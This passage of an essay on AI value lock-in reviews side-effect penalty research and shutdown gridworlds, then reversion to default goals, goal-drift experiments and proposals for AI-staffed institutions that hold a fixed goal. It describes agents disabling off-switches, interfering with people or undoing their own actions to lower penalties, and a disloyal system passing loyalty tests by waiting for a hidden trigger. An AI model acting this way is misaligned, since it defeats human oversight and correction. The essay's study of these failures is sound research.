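An older measure, plain unreachability, didn't cause interference even when it measured change from the starting state. It is 1 − R(s; s′), so it depends only on whether the agent can get back to the reference state. In the restaurant, the agent can never get back to the starting state, so it receives the maximum penalty whatever it does and gains nothing by saving the sushi.

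This was luck more than good design. In the policing example, the city can stay in A, so unreachability would give a penalty of 1 for the reform and 0 for blocking it. The measure is also useless once the agent has done anything irreversible, because breaking a hundred vases then carries the same penalty as breaking one. In another gridworld, a box blocked the way to the goal, and any push was irreversible. Agents with the unreachability penalty took the shortest route and pushed the box permanently into a corner, while agents with the other two measures pushed it somewhere it could still be moved.

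### Undoing the task, and keeping mistakes

The inaction state removes the incentive to take the sushi but creates another problem, called offsetting. In a second conveyor-belt world, a vase will fall off the end of the belt and break, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent keeps being penalized for it. With several of the penalties, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

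A city council might reward a system once for saving a library from closure, but penalise it for differences from how the city would have been without it. The library would have closed in that case, so after collecting the reward, the system has a reason to close it. The penalty pushes the city towards what would have happened without the system, rather than keeping it as it was.

The stepwise inaction state prevents this because the agent is penalized only once for each action, at the time it acts. All the stepwise penalties did well with the vase. Some effects are delayed, so a stepwise penalty must also include the predicted effects of each action. If it compared only the present moment, an agent that put a vase on the belt would receive no penalty when the vase broke three steps later, because by then it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing more.

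A stepwise penalty also gives the agent no reason to clean up after itself. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, knowing that the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't cancel the penalty. In the city, a system that closed a bridge for a marathon would compare the next day's options with a city whose bridge is already closed. The system's own mistakes would become part of the status quo, as would everyone's reforms.

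Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, concluded that offsetting, where an agent undoes the effects of its own actions, was still an unsolved problem. It is desirable for an agent to close a door it has opened but not to put a vase it has rescued back on the conveyor belt, and the existing reference states either allowed both actions or prevented both.

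### The off-switch

Krakovna and colleagues also tested whether their agents would let somebody stop them. In this gridworld, the agent can disable an off-switch that could otherwise end the episode before it reaches its goal. The agent left the switch alone under every penalty measured from the starting state, and they think this is probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. When relative reachability and attainable utility were measured from the inaction state, the agent disabled the switch if the penalty counted only losses, but not if it counted all differences. An agent that stays on has more options than one that shuts down, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it from disabling the switch.

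Measuring change against the starting state therefore led the agent to steal the sushi but also to let itself be switched off. A council that tested only whether it could switch its system off might be reassured, even though the system would prevent the city from changing for as long as it ran.

The favourable part of this result may not be reliable. Turner and colleagues ran a similar test, in which the agent had two steps before shutdown to disable the switch. Their attainable-utility agent that measured change against the starting state disabled it, except at penalty weights so high that it never completed its task. The same agent also stopped a pallet on its way to a human, so it had both faults. Their preferred design, which uses the stepwise inaction state and counts all differences, passed all five of their tests. However, Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalising gains as well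 as losses can make it harder for an agent to make changes that people want.

### Doing nothing is not always neutral

The inaction reference states rely on the agent having a harmless way to do nothing. Krakovna and colleagues raise this problem themselves, using the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee all over the seats doesn't count as a side effect, so the agent is not penalized for it. A better reference would be "keep following the road", but the designer would have to define a suitable default like this for every task.

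For the city this is a serious objection. If the system does nothing for a day, the buses stop and nobody polices the streets. Almost anything it does to the residents looks mild by comparison. Defining inaction as never having installed the system avoids the stopped buses, but after ten years nobody can say with any confidence what that city would be like. (The next section considers inaction as something for a system to fall back on.)

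Using the starting state as the baseline avoids these difficulties, because the council has records of the city on the day of the handover and nobody has to imagine a different history. An official who had read none of these papers could easily write a contract that requires rents, noise and crime in each district to stay close to their levels on the day of signing. Such a contract would in effect contain a starting-state penalty.

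### Preferences in the state of the world

Another approach is to infer which features of the starting state people care about. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that enters a room where a woman called Alice has been living and finds an intact vase in the middle of the floor. Alice must have been walking around it, so she probably wants it intact. The paper's algorithm considers different preferences Alice might have, simulates how she would have acted on each, and chooses the preferences that make the observed room most likely.

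In one test, a toy train runs around a track while the robot goes to a door. A robot penalized for any departure from the starting features immediately broke the train, because this kept the train's location the same. The robot with inferred preferences left the train running, because it had inferred that Alice wanted the train unbroken and didn't care where on the track it was.

This is an improvement over penalising all change. It can even lead a robot to act: in one test, the robot saw apples in a basket and went on to harvest more. But Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred preferences "will usually prefer the status quo". Krakovna and colleagues expected the method to cause interference in worlds that change, because it still uses the starting state. The toy train is evidence against this, but it comes from only one small world, where the train's motion was already normal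 before the robot arrived. The method would treat a custom that residents have kept up for decades more like the vase, as something to preserve, and would treat a movement to end the custom as a threat to it.

The method has a further problem when people have lived with an arrangement for a long time. Shah and colleagues varied how long the algorithm assumed Alice had been acting. The longer a vase had survived, the stronger the evidence that she cared about it. If she had collected only two apples in 100 steps, the algorithm inferred that she didn't care much about apples. Applied to a society, this reasoning would treat a century-old injustice as something people strongly wanted to keep, and a reform movement that had achieved little in a century as something they barely wanted. The people who wanted change might have lacked power, but the model has only one person, Alice, and nobody who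 opposes her. Shah and colleagues suggest modelling several people with different goals, which would address part of the problem.

The algorithm also needed hand-picked features and a complete model of its environment. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced these with learned models and recovered a skill from a single state in a physics simulator. However, this test did not involve any disagreement about how the simulated body should move.

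A more modest use of these methods would be to prompt the system to consult people. Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot could tell Alice when its instructions conflict with her inferred preferences. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a large penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback. The city's system would then report that a reform differed greatly from the old arrangement and leave the decision to the council.

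### Keeping future tasks possible

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues starts from a different reason to avoid side effects: people may want the agent to do something else next. An agent that breaks a vase can't later put flowers in it. The agent therefore gets a bonus for being able to complete possible future tasks, each of which is to reach a randomly chosen state.

Keeping options open sounds harmless, but it also creates a reason to interfere. Suppose the world will move from state 0 to state 1 unless the agent prevents it, and nothing leads back. Let F(0) and F(1) be the probabilities that the next task requires state 0 or state 1. The paper shows that the agent does better by preventing the change whenever

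F(0) > (1 − γ) × F(1),

where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, people must be at least 100 times as likely to want state 1 as state 0 before the agent has no reason to prevent the change. An agent in state 0 can still move to state 1 later, at the cost of a single step, so waiting is nearly free. A city system with this bonus could hold back a reform that almost everyone wanted, in case they changed their minds.

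The paper's remedy is to compare the agent with one that follows a default policy, such as doing nothing. The agent gets no bonus for keeping a task possible if the task would have become impossible by default. Since the human would have eaten the sushi anyway, saving it earns no bonus. The researchers tested this in a version of the restaurant where the agent had to take a longer route to interfere. The agent interfered in every episode without the comparison and in none with it. When a neural network estimated the bonus instead, the agent interfered at a rate of 0.64 per episode without the comparison and 0.05 with it. The agents that interfered went out of their way to take the dish, unlike those in the 2018 restaurant.

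Krakovna and colleagues prove that the remedy removes the incentive to interfere, but only in a world without chance. In their example, a human walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. To treat the human properly, the agent has to know whether this is one of those times. A simulator can replay the same random events, but it is unclear how anyone could do this outside a simulation. The city has the same problem with a tenants' campaign that might or might not have succeeded without the system.

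The proof also sets the task reward to zero, because the paper defines interference as departing from the default for a purpose other than the task. If the task is to keep the index at 90, blocking a march is part of the task, and the remedy doesn't apply.

### From a gridworld to a city

Part of the restaurant result doesn't depend on the size of the environment, though it is reasonable to doubt that a few squares and one diner can show anything about a society. If an agent's penalty rises when other people make an irreversible change, and the agent can stop them while giving up little else, it gains by stopping them. The policing example had the same structure without a grid.

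Whether a real system would act on this incentive is much less certain. Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say isn't feasible in anything more complex than a gridworld. They also gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. A city's engineers would have to choose a few features and estimate the rest, and the system might never learn that it could lower its penalty by refusing a permit. It would probably learn this faster if the features were few and easy to control.

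Societies are also very sensitive to small events. Lindner and colleagues point out that in such a world almost any action changes the future, so a strong penalty on differences from the future without that action would stop the agent from acting at all. Reducing the penalty's weight might not help, because the useful range can be very narrow. An engineer who lowers the weight step by step could go straight from a system that does nothing to one that does damage. An inactive system wouldn't lock in anything, and the council would presumably switch it off.

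The gridworlds are good evidence that a starting-state penalty gives an AI system an incentive to interfere, but weak evidence about how a deployed system would behave. Researchers were also able to find this fault with little effort, before anyone had used such a penalty in a high-stakes system such as one that runs a city.

### Work since 2025

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction state as its baseline instead of the starting state, partly because the starting state might penalise changes that the agent didn't cause. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility but adjusts the penalty's weight while the system runs, and guarantees a limit on how often the system commits violations. This helps with choosing β, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a violation.

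*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility and the future-tasks method protect the agent's own options. The policing example assumed that the system and the residents could reach the same states. If the reform instead takes policing away from the system but lets residents reverse it at the next election, the residents have lost no options. The system, however, can no longer bring about A or C by its own actions, so a starting-state penalty could count the reform as a heavy loss. The paper proposes letting the agent pursue its own objective only within a constraint based on the people affected.

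For agents built on language models, much of the research concerns individual actions rather than states of the world. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes labels that mark a software tool as read-only or destructive, and guards that block calls whose effects are hard to reverse. These guards restrict only the agent's own actions, so they give it no reason to stop anyone else. They also wouldn't prevent much of the interference in the city, because refusing a march permit is easy to reverse, at least until the day of the march.

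Language-model training often uses a different kind of fixed reference. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that developers often keep a model close to its pretrained version during reinforcement learning. This reference is a way of behaving, so the model gains nothing by keeping the world as it was, but the training holds it near its earlier behaviour. The paper considers learning people's preferences continuously as an alternative to fixing a reward in advance. In the city, a system that did this could learn that residents now want neighbourhood assemblies to run the police, even if nobody wanted that on the day it took over.

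## Default goals and the return to them

The argument for lock-in depends on the city's system keeping its goal over time. The system could do this even if the council gave it new instructions every year, as long as it went back to the old goal whenever those instructions stopped applying.

The phrase "default goal" has no settled technical definition. It can mean a fallback that engineers wrote for emergencies, or a stored copy of a system's original values that somebody restores on purpose. It can also mean habits that a language model picked up early in training and may slide back to, though nobody chose them as its goal. Each can lead to reversion, in which a system returns to a default goal after later instructions or training had moved it away. But the causes differ, so a council that had guarded against one kind of reversion could still be vulnerable to another.

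### A fallback with no clock

Suppose the council drops the public-order index and has the mayor sign a new set of instructions every January. The engineers add a fallback for when no signed instruction is in force or the system can't tell which of two applies. Doing nothing would stop the buses, so they have the system renew every existing permit, refuse every new one and spend the same sum on each service as it did the year before.

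This policy works very well when an outage lasts an hour. If a cyberattack takes the town hall offline one morning, the market traders keep trading, and a family that wants to hold a street party gets an answer that afternoon.

The same policy goes wrong later, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the system must decide whether to approve a block of flats. Approving it without a valid instruction carries a 5% chance of a mistake that loses the city 100 units, so the expected loss from acting is 5. Each hour of delay loses 0.01, so the loss from waiting one hour is 500 times smaller. After 500 hours, or about three weeks, the two losses are equal, and after fifty years the delay has lost the city nearly 4,400 units. The engineers were right to make the system wait at first, but their fallback applies whenever no signed instruction is in force, however long the delay has lasted.

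Now suppose a regional government abolishes the post of mayor and nobody amends the software. The fallback starts because there is no mayor to sign an instruction, and nobody else has the authority to end it. In the first year hardly anyone minds. After five years, permits to trade in the main square have become valuable because no new ones are issued, and some holders have moved away and rent theirs out. After fifty years, the square in effect belongs to the grandchildren of people who happened to have a stall when the fallback started, and everybody who came later pays them rent. The parks budget is still the same sum, but with inflation at 2% a year it buys only 37% as much.

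The fallback kept permits and budgets fixed while the population and prices changed. This produced a hereditary class of market landlords that nobody had chosen to create. The landlords would now resist any attempt to end the arrangement.

The fallback can also have a conservative effect while the mayor is still in office, because a system is more likely to be unsure in unfamiliar situations. For example, it approves a routine permit for a football match but refuses one for a street assembly as a precaution, because the assembly fits none of its categories. The system therefore refuses new kinds of activity more often than old ones, even though it has no goal of opposing reform.

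When an instruction expires, the system switches to its fallback. Giving instructions an expiry date therefore helps only if the city could live with the fallback for a long time, or if the fallback passes the decision to a named person after, say, thirty days.

### Restoring the original values

A reset is a return to old values that somebody intends. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution facing a new situation or a high-stakes decision could start up a completely reset copy of an AI system, one that acts on the original values. The copy would have had no earlier chance to drift, and the institution would tell it only what it needed to judge the case. Systems that do routine work could go back to a well-tested state at frequent intervals. (Resets are one part of a larger plan for keeping an institution stable, which the next section covers.)

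The city council stores a copy of the system on the day of the handover, after months of testing, and technicians restore that copy every January. This is sensible because a year of contact with residents, lobbyists and hackers may have altered the system in ways nobody checked. But the reset also removes whatever the system learned for good reasons. By the tenth year, the running system may have learned that street assemblies cause no trouble, while the stored copy still classes them as unlicensed gatherings.

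Somebody therefore has to brief the restored copy on the years it missed, and a slanted briefing could steer its decisions. Forethought suggests starting several copies, informing them in different ways and letting some of them comment on how to inform the others. This would help with a dishonest briefing, but every copy would still judge the briefing by values that date from the handover.

The technicians also need a way to recognise drift. Forethought's warning signs include a system endorsing options that less-informed versions of itself strongly reject, or showing doubt about the institution's original principles. Those signs would appear if lobbyists had corrupted the city's system, but also if residents had changed their minds after a long and fair debate and the system had followed them. Comparing the system with its stored copy would do little to distinguish the two cases.

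If the council debates the stored copy every few years and certifies a new one, the reset is little more than a backup. But if nobody replaces the copy for fifty years, the city changes and the stored values fit it less and less well. Forethought's report mentions an extreme remedy, which it doesn't recommend: the institution could halt technological and social progress to prevent situations in which the original values give no clear answer. A system that runs only buses and permits couldn't do this, but the example shows how a reset meant to keep software from changing could give an institution a reason to stop society from changing too.

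### A city restored from memory

Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956) imagines an extreme form of reset in Diaspar, an enclosed city billions of years in the future. Moylan (1977), in *Ideological Contradiction in Clarke's The City and the Stars*, writes that the city's Central Computer stores the genetic code and memories of its citizens. It re-creates them in perfect bodies for lives of a thousand years, then returns them to storage until their next life. The buildings and machinery also last because "eternity circuits" maintain everything of value, according to Gaydosik (2019) in *The City and the Stars by Arthur C. Clarke*. When the hero, Alvin, finds a forgotten transit line, it still runs.

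Diaspar's designers also changed the people. *Diaspar*, a short Vanderbilt University essay on the city, quotes one of the city's founders, who says near the end of the novel that they robbed the human spirit "of ambition and the fiercer passions" so that it would be content. The citizens have a council and may do more or less what they like, but nearly all of them are terrified of going outside the city.

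Diaspar's designers worried about stagnation, so they built in two sources of change, Jesters and Uniques. Jesters cause small crises. Lou and Tong's *The Opposition and Unity of Individualism and Collectivism in SF* quotes Clarke's phrase for these, "calculated amounts of disorder". Uniques are people with no previous lives, who don't share the general fear. Alvin is the fifteenth Unique in a billion years. The other fourteen reached Lys, a farming society beyond the desert, and stayed there, so Diaspar went on as before. Alvin comes back, and his discoveries reunite the two societies.

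Diaspar does change in the end, but the rate of change was part of the default. Citizens could do nothing to make Uniques appear more often than once every 67 million years, and probably wouldn't have thought of trying. The designers may have fixed the direction of change as well. Moylan, whose reading is Marxist and rather hostile, argues that Clarke makes Alvin a leader within his society instead of a rebel against it, and that Alvin's success starts humanity back toward its old galactic empire. The problem remains even if one rejects Moylan's politics, because people who build in a source of change will tend to build in the kind of change they would have liked.

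The novel is no better as evidence about real systems than Williamson's story about the humanoids, but it shows that a default can last for a reason other than force, since Diaspar's machines hardly ever need to stop anyone from leaving.

### Do trained models slide back?

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict a very large amount of text. Developers then fine-tune it on a far smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions and avoids harmful answers. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that models are elastic, meaning that a fine-tuned model tends to return to its pre-trained behaviour when further training disturbs it. They define a model as elastic if a simple procedure, using far less data than the fine-tuning did, brings it back to within a fixed distance of its state before fine-tuning.

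Their theory treats a model as a way of compressing its training data, since a model that predicts a text well can also compress it well. Suppose a model has learned a large dataset D₁ and a small one D₂, and then receives a little new data that resembles neither. Under their assumptions, its fit to D₂ worsens faster than its fit to D₁ by a factor of roughly

k = |D₁| / |D₂|,

where the bars mean the size of each dataset. If the pre-training text is 10,000 times as large as the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned behaviour should wear away on the order of 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. The derivation assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which they consider the main weakness of the theory.

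They tested the idea in two ways. In the first experiments, they divided each of three fine-tuning datasets into thirds and saved a copy of the model after training on each third. They then trained earlier copies to imitate the answers of later ones, and later copies to imitate earlier ones. They compared the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the answers it is learning. Training later copies to imitate earlier ones gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models with between 7 and 13 billion parameters. The difference ranged from 0.0961 (0.2268 against 0.3229) down to 0.0002 (0.1719 against 0.1721).

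These results are consistent with a pull from pre-training, but they don't separate it from other causes. A later copy has already been through the earlier copy's state, and that alone might make the state easier to return to.

The other experiments tested the idea of a return more directly. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B, on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe conversations. They then trained the models on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more positive or safe examples scored better at first, but their scores fell faster during the second round of training and ended up lower. The decline then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the model arriving near its pre-trained behaviour. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the early fall was steeper in the larger models. It was also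 steeper in versions of TinyLlama that had been pre-trained on more text.

All of these models are small by current standards, and Ji and colleagues did not track elasticity over a model's entire training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses their account to explain why fine-tuning so easily damages safety training, but it cites their experiments as support, so it isn't independent confirmation.

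If elasticity affected the city's system, the default would come from millions of old documents written without the city in mind. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the system to treat street assemblies as legitimate, although its pre-training text mostly describes unlicensed crowds as a nuisance. A later update might weaken the new behaviour and leave the old association in place. In the film-review and safety experiments, the later data directly opposed the earlier training, but Ji and colleagues also cite work in which harmless fine-tuning data weakened a model's safety. Even an update about parking rules could therefore conceivably weaken the new behaviour. The council would probably see only that the system had started refusing permits again, and it would need the developer to fix the problem.

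If nobody trains the model for fifty years, its parameters stay the same, so it does not return to its default goals. The danger of a return would come from many small, well-meant updates over a period that long.

### Agents that drift away from their goals

Experiments with AI agents suggest the opposite, that models lose their goals too easily. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News articles and emails from investors then pushed the agent towards the other goal, without ordering it to change. They scored drift by comparing each agent with one under no pressure. If the unpressured agent put 80% of its budget into shares that suited the goal and the pressured agent put in 60%, the score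 was 0.2.

When the instructions only stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.25 and 0.37 if the goal was cutting emissions and between 0.51 and 0.93 if it was making profits. Telling the models that the stated goal was their "one and only goal" removed nearly all the drift.

The agents gave up the goal of making profits more readily than the goal of lowering emissions. Arike and colleagues could not tell whether the models already preferred lower emissions or the emails arguing for them happened to be more persuasive. If the models did have that preference, their drift away from the assigned goal was also a return to an older one. These experiments may therefore conflict less with the research on elasticity than they seem to, because elasticity concerns habits in a model's parameters, while the experiments concern a goal in its instructions.

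In another test, the researchers had agents pursue profits for a while, as a means to cutting emissions, and then measured how often they failed to go back to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went back almost perfectly even after 64 rounds of seeking profits, whereas GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. The agents failed more by keeping the wrong shares than by buying them. Arike and colleagues think the main cause was that agents copied the pattern of their own earlier actions, though they call the evidence for this suggestive. The same tendency could keep the city's system in its fallback. After months of refusing permits in the mayor's absence, it might go on refusing them when the mayor came back.

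Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the work with newer models, mostly from 2025, in *Inherited Goal Drift*. Under the original pressure, every model except GPT-4o mini kept to its goal for 30 rounds with almost no drift. But several of these models drifted when they took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had been running badly, and only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted this. After the longest handovers, the new agents typically put new money into the right shares but did not sell the inherited ones.

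A hospital simulation in the same paper shows why resistance to drift isn't always good. The agents had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency queue. In every round, critical patients had a 20% chance of dying, and messages urged the agents to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models kept putting insured patients first. This was low drift by the paper's measure, but the models were faithfully following a bad rule. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may also lack corrigibility.

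None of this research shows a model locking in a social arrangement. Ji and colleagues measured the tone and safety of short texts, and the agents managed imaginary funds and patients. The results concern only whether a goal persists, and they suggest that this depends on the model, the wording of its instructions and what it has recently been doing.

### Would people notice and change the default?

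It may seem that people would notice a harmful default and change it before it had lasted for decades.

People would often revise a harmful default. One that stopped the buses would last about a day. The harm from the market permits is harder to notice because it builds up slowly and consists mainly of shops that never opened. How long such a default survives depends on the chance that somebody revises it in any given year. The table shows the chance that it is still in force after different periods, for several hypothetical yearly revision rates.

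| Chance of revision each year | Still in force after 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 10%, halving every decade | 35% | 21% | 13% |

The objection is basically correct at a steady 10% a year, but not at 1% or 2%. The bottom row may be the most realistic for the permits, since the officials who remember the fallback retire while the people who profit from it grow richer. In that row, the chance of lasting fifty years is about 26 times higher than at a steady 10%, even though the two cases are identical for the first decade.

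Which row is closest to the truth depends on officials, so experiments on models can't determine it. A city could find out by listing the defaults in its automated systems and looking up when somebody last changed each one. It should also record when somebody last reviewed each default and decided to keep it, since the software alone won't show this.

Even a review may not help much if residents have adapted to the default. People who have never seen a new stall in the square may not think to ask for one, even though nobody has redesigned their spirits the way the founders of Diaspar redesigned those of its citizens.

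Finally, changing the default only helps if the system acts on the change. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profits for 15 rounds, then rewrote the original instructions to make cutting emissions the goal, without telling the agents. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to, although the version of Claude that reasons before it answers did much better. An explicit message about the new goal might have been enough, but the test didn't include one. If the city's system behaved like the models that failed, it could go on refusing permits after officials had amended the default. Officials should therefore apply for a permit themselves soon after the change to check that it worked.

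## How long a fixed goal could be enforced

The hereditary stalls in the market square lasted fifty years mainly because nobody reviewed the fallback that created them. A goal might last far longer if an institution set out to keep it and had the power to defend it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI would make it feasible, though not necessarily likely, for such an institution to keep its goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They rely on reasoning, supported by well-established results about computers and a few historical examples. Nobody has tested anything like the institution they describe.

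The institution would have to store its goal without losing any detail, staff itself with AI systems that pursue the goal, keep those systems from drifting away from it, and prevent anyone else from destroying the institution.

This argument depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that AGI exists. Systems that match people are enough, though developing very stable ones might take extra time after AGI arrives. The second is that most of the world's economic and military powers back the institution and equip it to defend itself. This would make it dominant, with uncontested military and economic power over its domain. The city's AI system is far from dominant, since a national government could stop it by sending in soldiers or just by cutting off the city's funding.

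### Storing the goal

An institution that lasts for a very long time will face cases its founders never considered, and written rules handle these badly. For example, we can't work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about dilemmas that new technologies raise, because they didn't record enough of their views. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest storing a mind instead of a text. An AI system could spend a long time discussing edge cases with the founders, and the institution could later start up a copy and ask it for a ruling. If whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer) became possible, the institution could ask a copy of a founder.

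The goal could therefore be quite subtle. The paper's examples include enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction, making sure people revere a particular religion, and always doing what some group of people would have wanted.

A stored mind is still a file, and hardware faults can corrupt files. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and let them vote. Suppose that each copy has a probability p = 0.001 of going bad in a given year, independently of the others. At the end of the year, the institution compares the copies, accepts the majority version and repairs the rest. With three copies, the vote fails only if at least two go bad in the same year, which has a probability of

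3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.000003.

With five copies, at least three have to go bad in the same year:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 0.00000001.

| Copies | Chance that the vote fails in a given year | Chance that the goal survives a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 3 in 1 million | 5% |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 99% |
| 7 | 3.5 in 100 billion | 99.997% |

Each extra pair of copies makes failure roughly 300 times rarer, so a few extra copies can preserve the data for a very long time. Good error-correcting codes are more efficient than plain copying. The noisy-channel theorem, a standard result in information theory, shows that they can achieve very low error rates with only modest extra storage. Errors could also build up over the many steps of a computation. To prevent this, the institution could run each step on several machines and pass on the most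 common answer. For a computation of w steps, the total work then grows in proportion to w log w, which is manageable even for enormous computations.

The arithmetic depends on the copies failing independently. A meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy inside, so Finnveden and his co-authors would spread the copies around the world. But copies on different continents may still run the same software. Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that a shared flaw ruins all of them at once. The goal's chance of surviving a million years then falls to about 0.005%, whether the institution has five copies or five thousand. Finnveden and his co-authors think that large failures tend to be noticeable and that the institution could replace lost copies one at a time. This is reasonable for earthquakes but less so for a faulty update that reaches every site on the same night.

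Voting also preserves mistakes. Suppose the city council meant to set the public-order limit at 80 and somebody typed 90. All five copies would contain 90, the vote would be unanimous every year, and after a million years there would be a 99% chance that the file still contained 90. Voting would also preserve a rule that made sense when the council wrote it but stopped making sense later, such as the one that counts street assemblies as disorder. Voting only compares the copies with one another, so adding more copies can't reveal that the council wanted something else.

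### Staffing the institution

Human officials want things for themselves, such as status, safety and time with their families, and an institution that depends on them has to allow for this. With AGI, the institution could give every essential job to AI systems that share its goal. Finnveden and his co-authors accept that these systems can be imperfect, as long as they are generally competent and fail only by accident, never choosing an action because it would damage the institution. Occasional accidents are a smaller threat than deliberate sabotage, which can be timed for when the institution is most vulnerable.

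Nobody yet knows how to build highly capable AI systems that reliably pursue a fixed goal, and the problem could be very difficult. A dominant institution would probably face an easier version of it. Human-level systems would be good enough. The institution could ban everyone else's AI systems, so its own wouldn't have to compete, and it could spend years studying how a single system works before using it. The systems' values also wouldn't have to match the founders' exactly. For example, a system that enforces a weapons ban has to stop flagrant violations without interfering much in normal life, but it may not matter if it handles some borderline cases differently than its creators would.

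Founders might prefer one imperfect handover of their values to an AI system over hundreds between human generations. But the system would then preserve its own version of those values, including the parts it got wrong. Such errors are more worrying when the goal is a whole social arrangement.

Alignment may also never become reliable enough for AI systems to enforce a fixed goal. Finnveden and his co-authors reply that failing to solve alignment would more likely leave misaligned AI systems in charge than leave an ordinary human world without stable institutions. This may well be right, but it doesn't support their claim that an institution could keep a goal its founders had chosen. They leave open whether a world run by misaligned systems would be stable.

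The experiments on goal drift in the previous section offer weak evidence that a goal might not stay fixed, since several models drifted after taking over from a weaker one. A long-lived institution would constantly hand over work between systems, but it would also test them far more thoroughly than those researchers could.

### Keeping the goal from drifting

Digital error correction keeps a program running as written, but it doesn't prevent the program from changing its goals while learning, because the program is still running as written when that happens. An AI system that runs an institution has to learn about new situations, and the concepts that its goal depends on could change meaning as it learns. For example, a system that protects "citizens" would have to decide what the word covers once people can copy their minds.

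In *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill argues that AGI could preserve values indefinitely because software doesn't age. The economist Robin Hanson replies in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that immortality is far from enough to keep values stable. He argues that firms, clubs, cities and nations are also roughly immortal, yet their values often change a great deal, and that software "consistently rots". He also doubts that an AGI would keep its values in a separate module that learning never changes.

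Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman don't rely on such a module. Most of their remedies are meant for systems whose values are spread across many habits of thought. The institution could combine the resets described in the previous section with several other remedies of this kind.

The institution could have less experienced systems supervise more experienced ones. A research system might need to think about a subject for months, which could change its values. Copies that had spent only a few hours on the subject would have to approve each of its designs. They might not follow all of the reasoning, but they could block anything that looked catastrophic. For important decisions, many systems with slightly different backgrounds could vote, which would cancel out random drift in their values. Voting wouldn't help if the same experience had shifted all of them in the same direction.

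If the goal was complicated, a central group of systems could interpret it, and the rest would only have to follow the group's rulings. Checking that they followed the rulings would be easier than checking that millions of systems each understood the goal correctly. But relying on a central group would create a single point of failure, so Finnveden and his co-authors suggest having several interpreters that settle their disagreements before anyone acts.

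The institution would also test its systems' loyalty in simulated crises. A disloyal system might pass by misbehaving only when it saw something the testers couldn't produce. For example, it could wait until it saw the factors of a particular enormous number, which are very hard to find but easy to check. The institution could respond by supervising any system that receives an unprecedented input, or by reading the system's internal computations. Finnveden and his co-authors think it more likely than not that an institution willing to devote the resources to this could eventually build AGI that was transparent enough.

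Much of Hanson's comparison with firms doesn't apply to AI systems under these measures, because a firm can't restore its founding employees from a backup or read its managers' thoughts. But firms also change because their markets change, and restoring an AI system from a backup doesn't stop the world around it from changing.

Finnveden and his co-authors describe more drastic remedies for this problem. If some argument reliably caused trouble, the institution could train simple AI systems to recognise it and keep it away from everyone else. It could stop its systems from doing philosophy at all and, with enough power, stop the rest of the world from doing it too. Values that made no sense on reflection could then survive because nobody reflected on them. The most drastic remedy is to halt technological and social progress, as mentioned in the previous section.

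The filter might be harder to build than it sounds, because a simple system would have to recognise dangerous arguments that nobody had made before. Stopping all philosophy would avoid this difficulty, since the system wouldn't have to tell dangerous arguments from harmless ones. But philosophy may be hard to separate from engineering, because people can't decide how to use a powerful technology safely without asking what they value.

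Another objection is that institutions with very different starting goals might end up behaving alike if there are moral truths that any careful thinker would eventually discover. Finnveden and his co-authors accept that in this case their claim would apply only to institutions that refused to conduct some philosophical investigations. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill is more doubtful about such convergence and expects different human-directed futures to vary dramatically in value. The disagreement matters rather little for a static society, because an institution that wanted to keep a society as it was would have a good reason to stop any reflection that could change its goals.

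### Disasters, rebels and rivals

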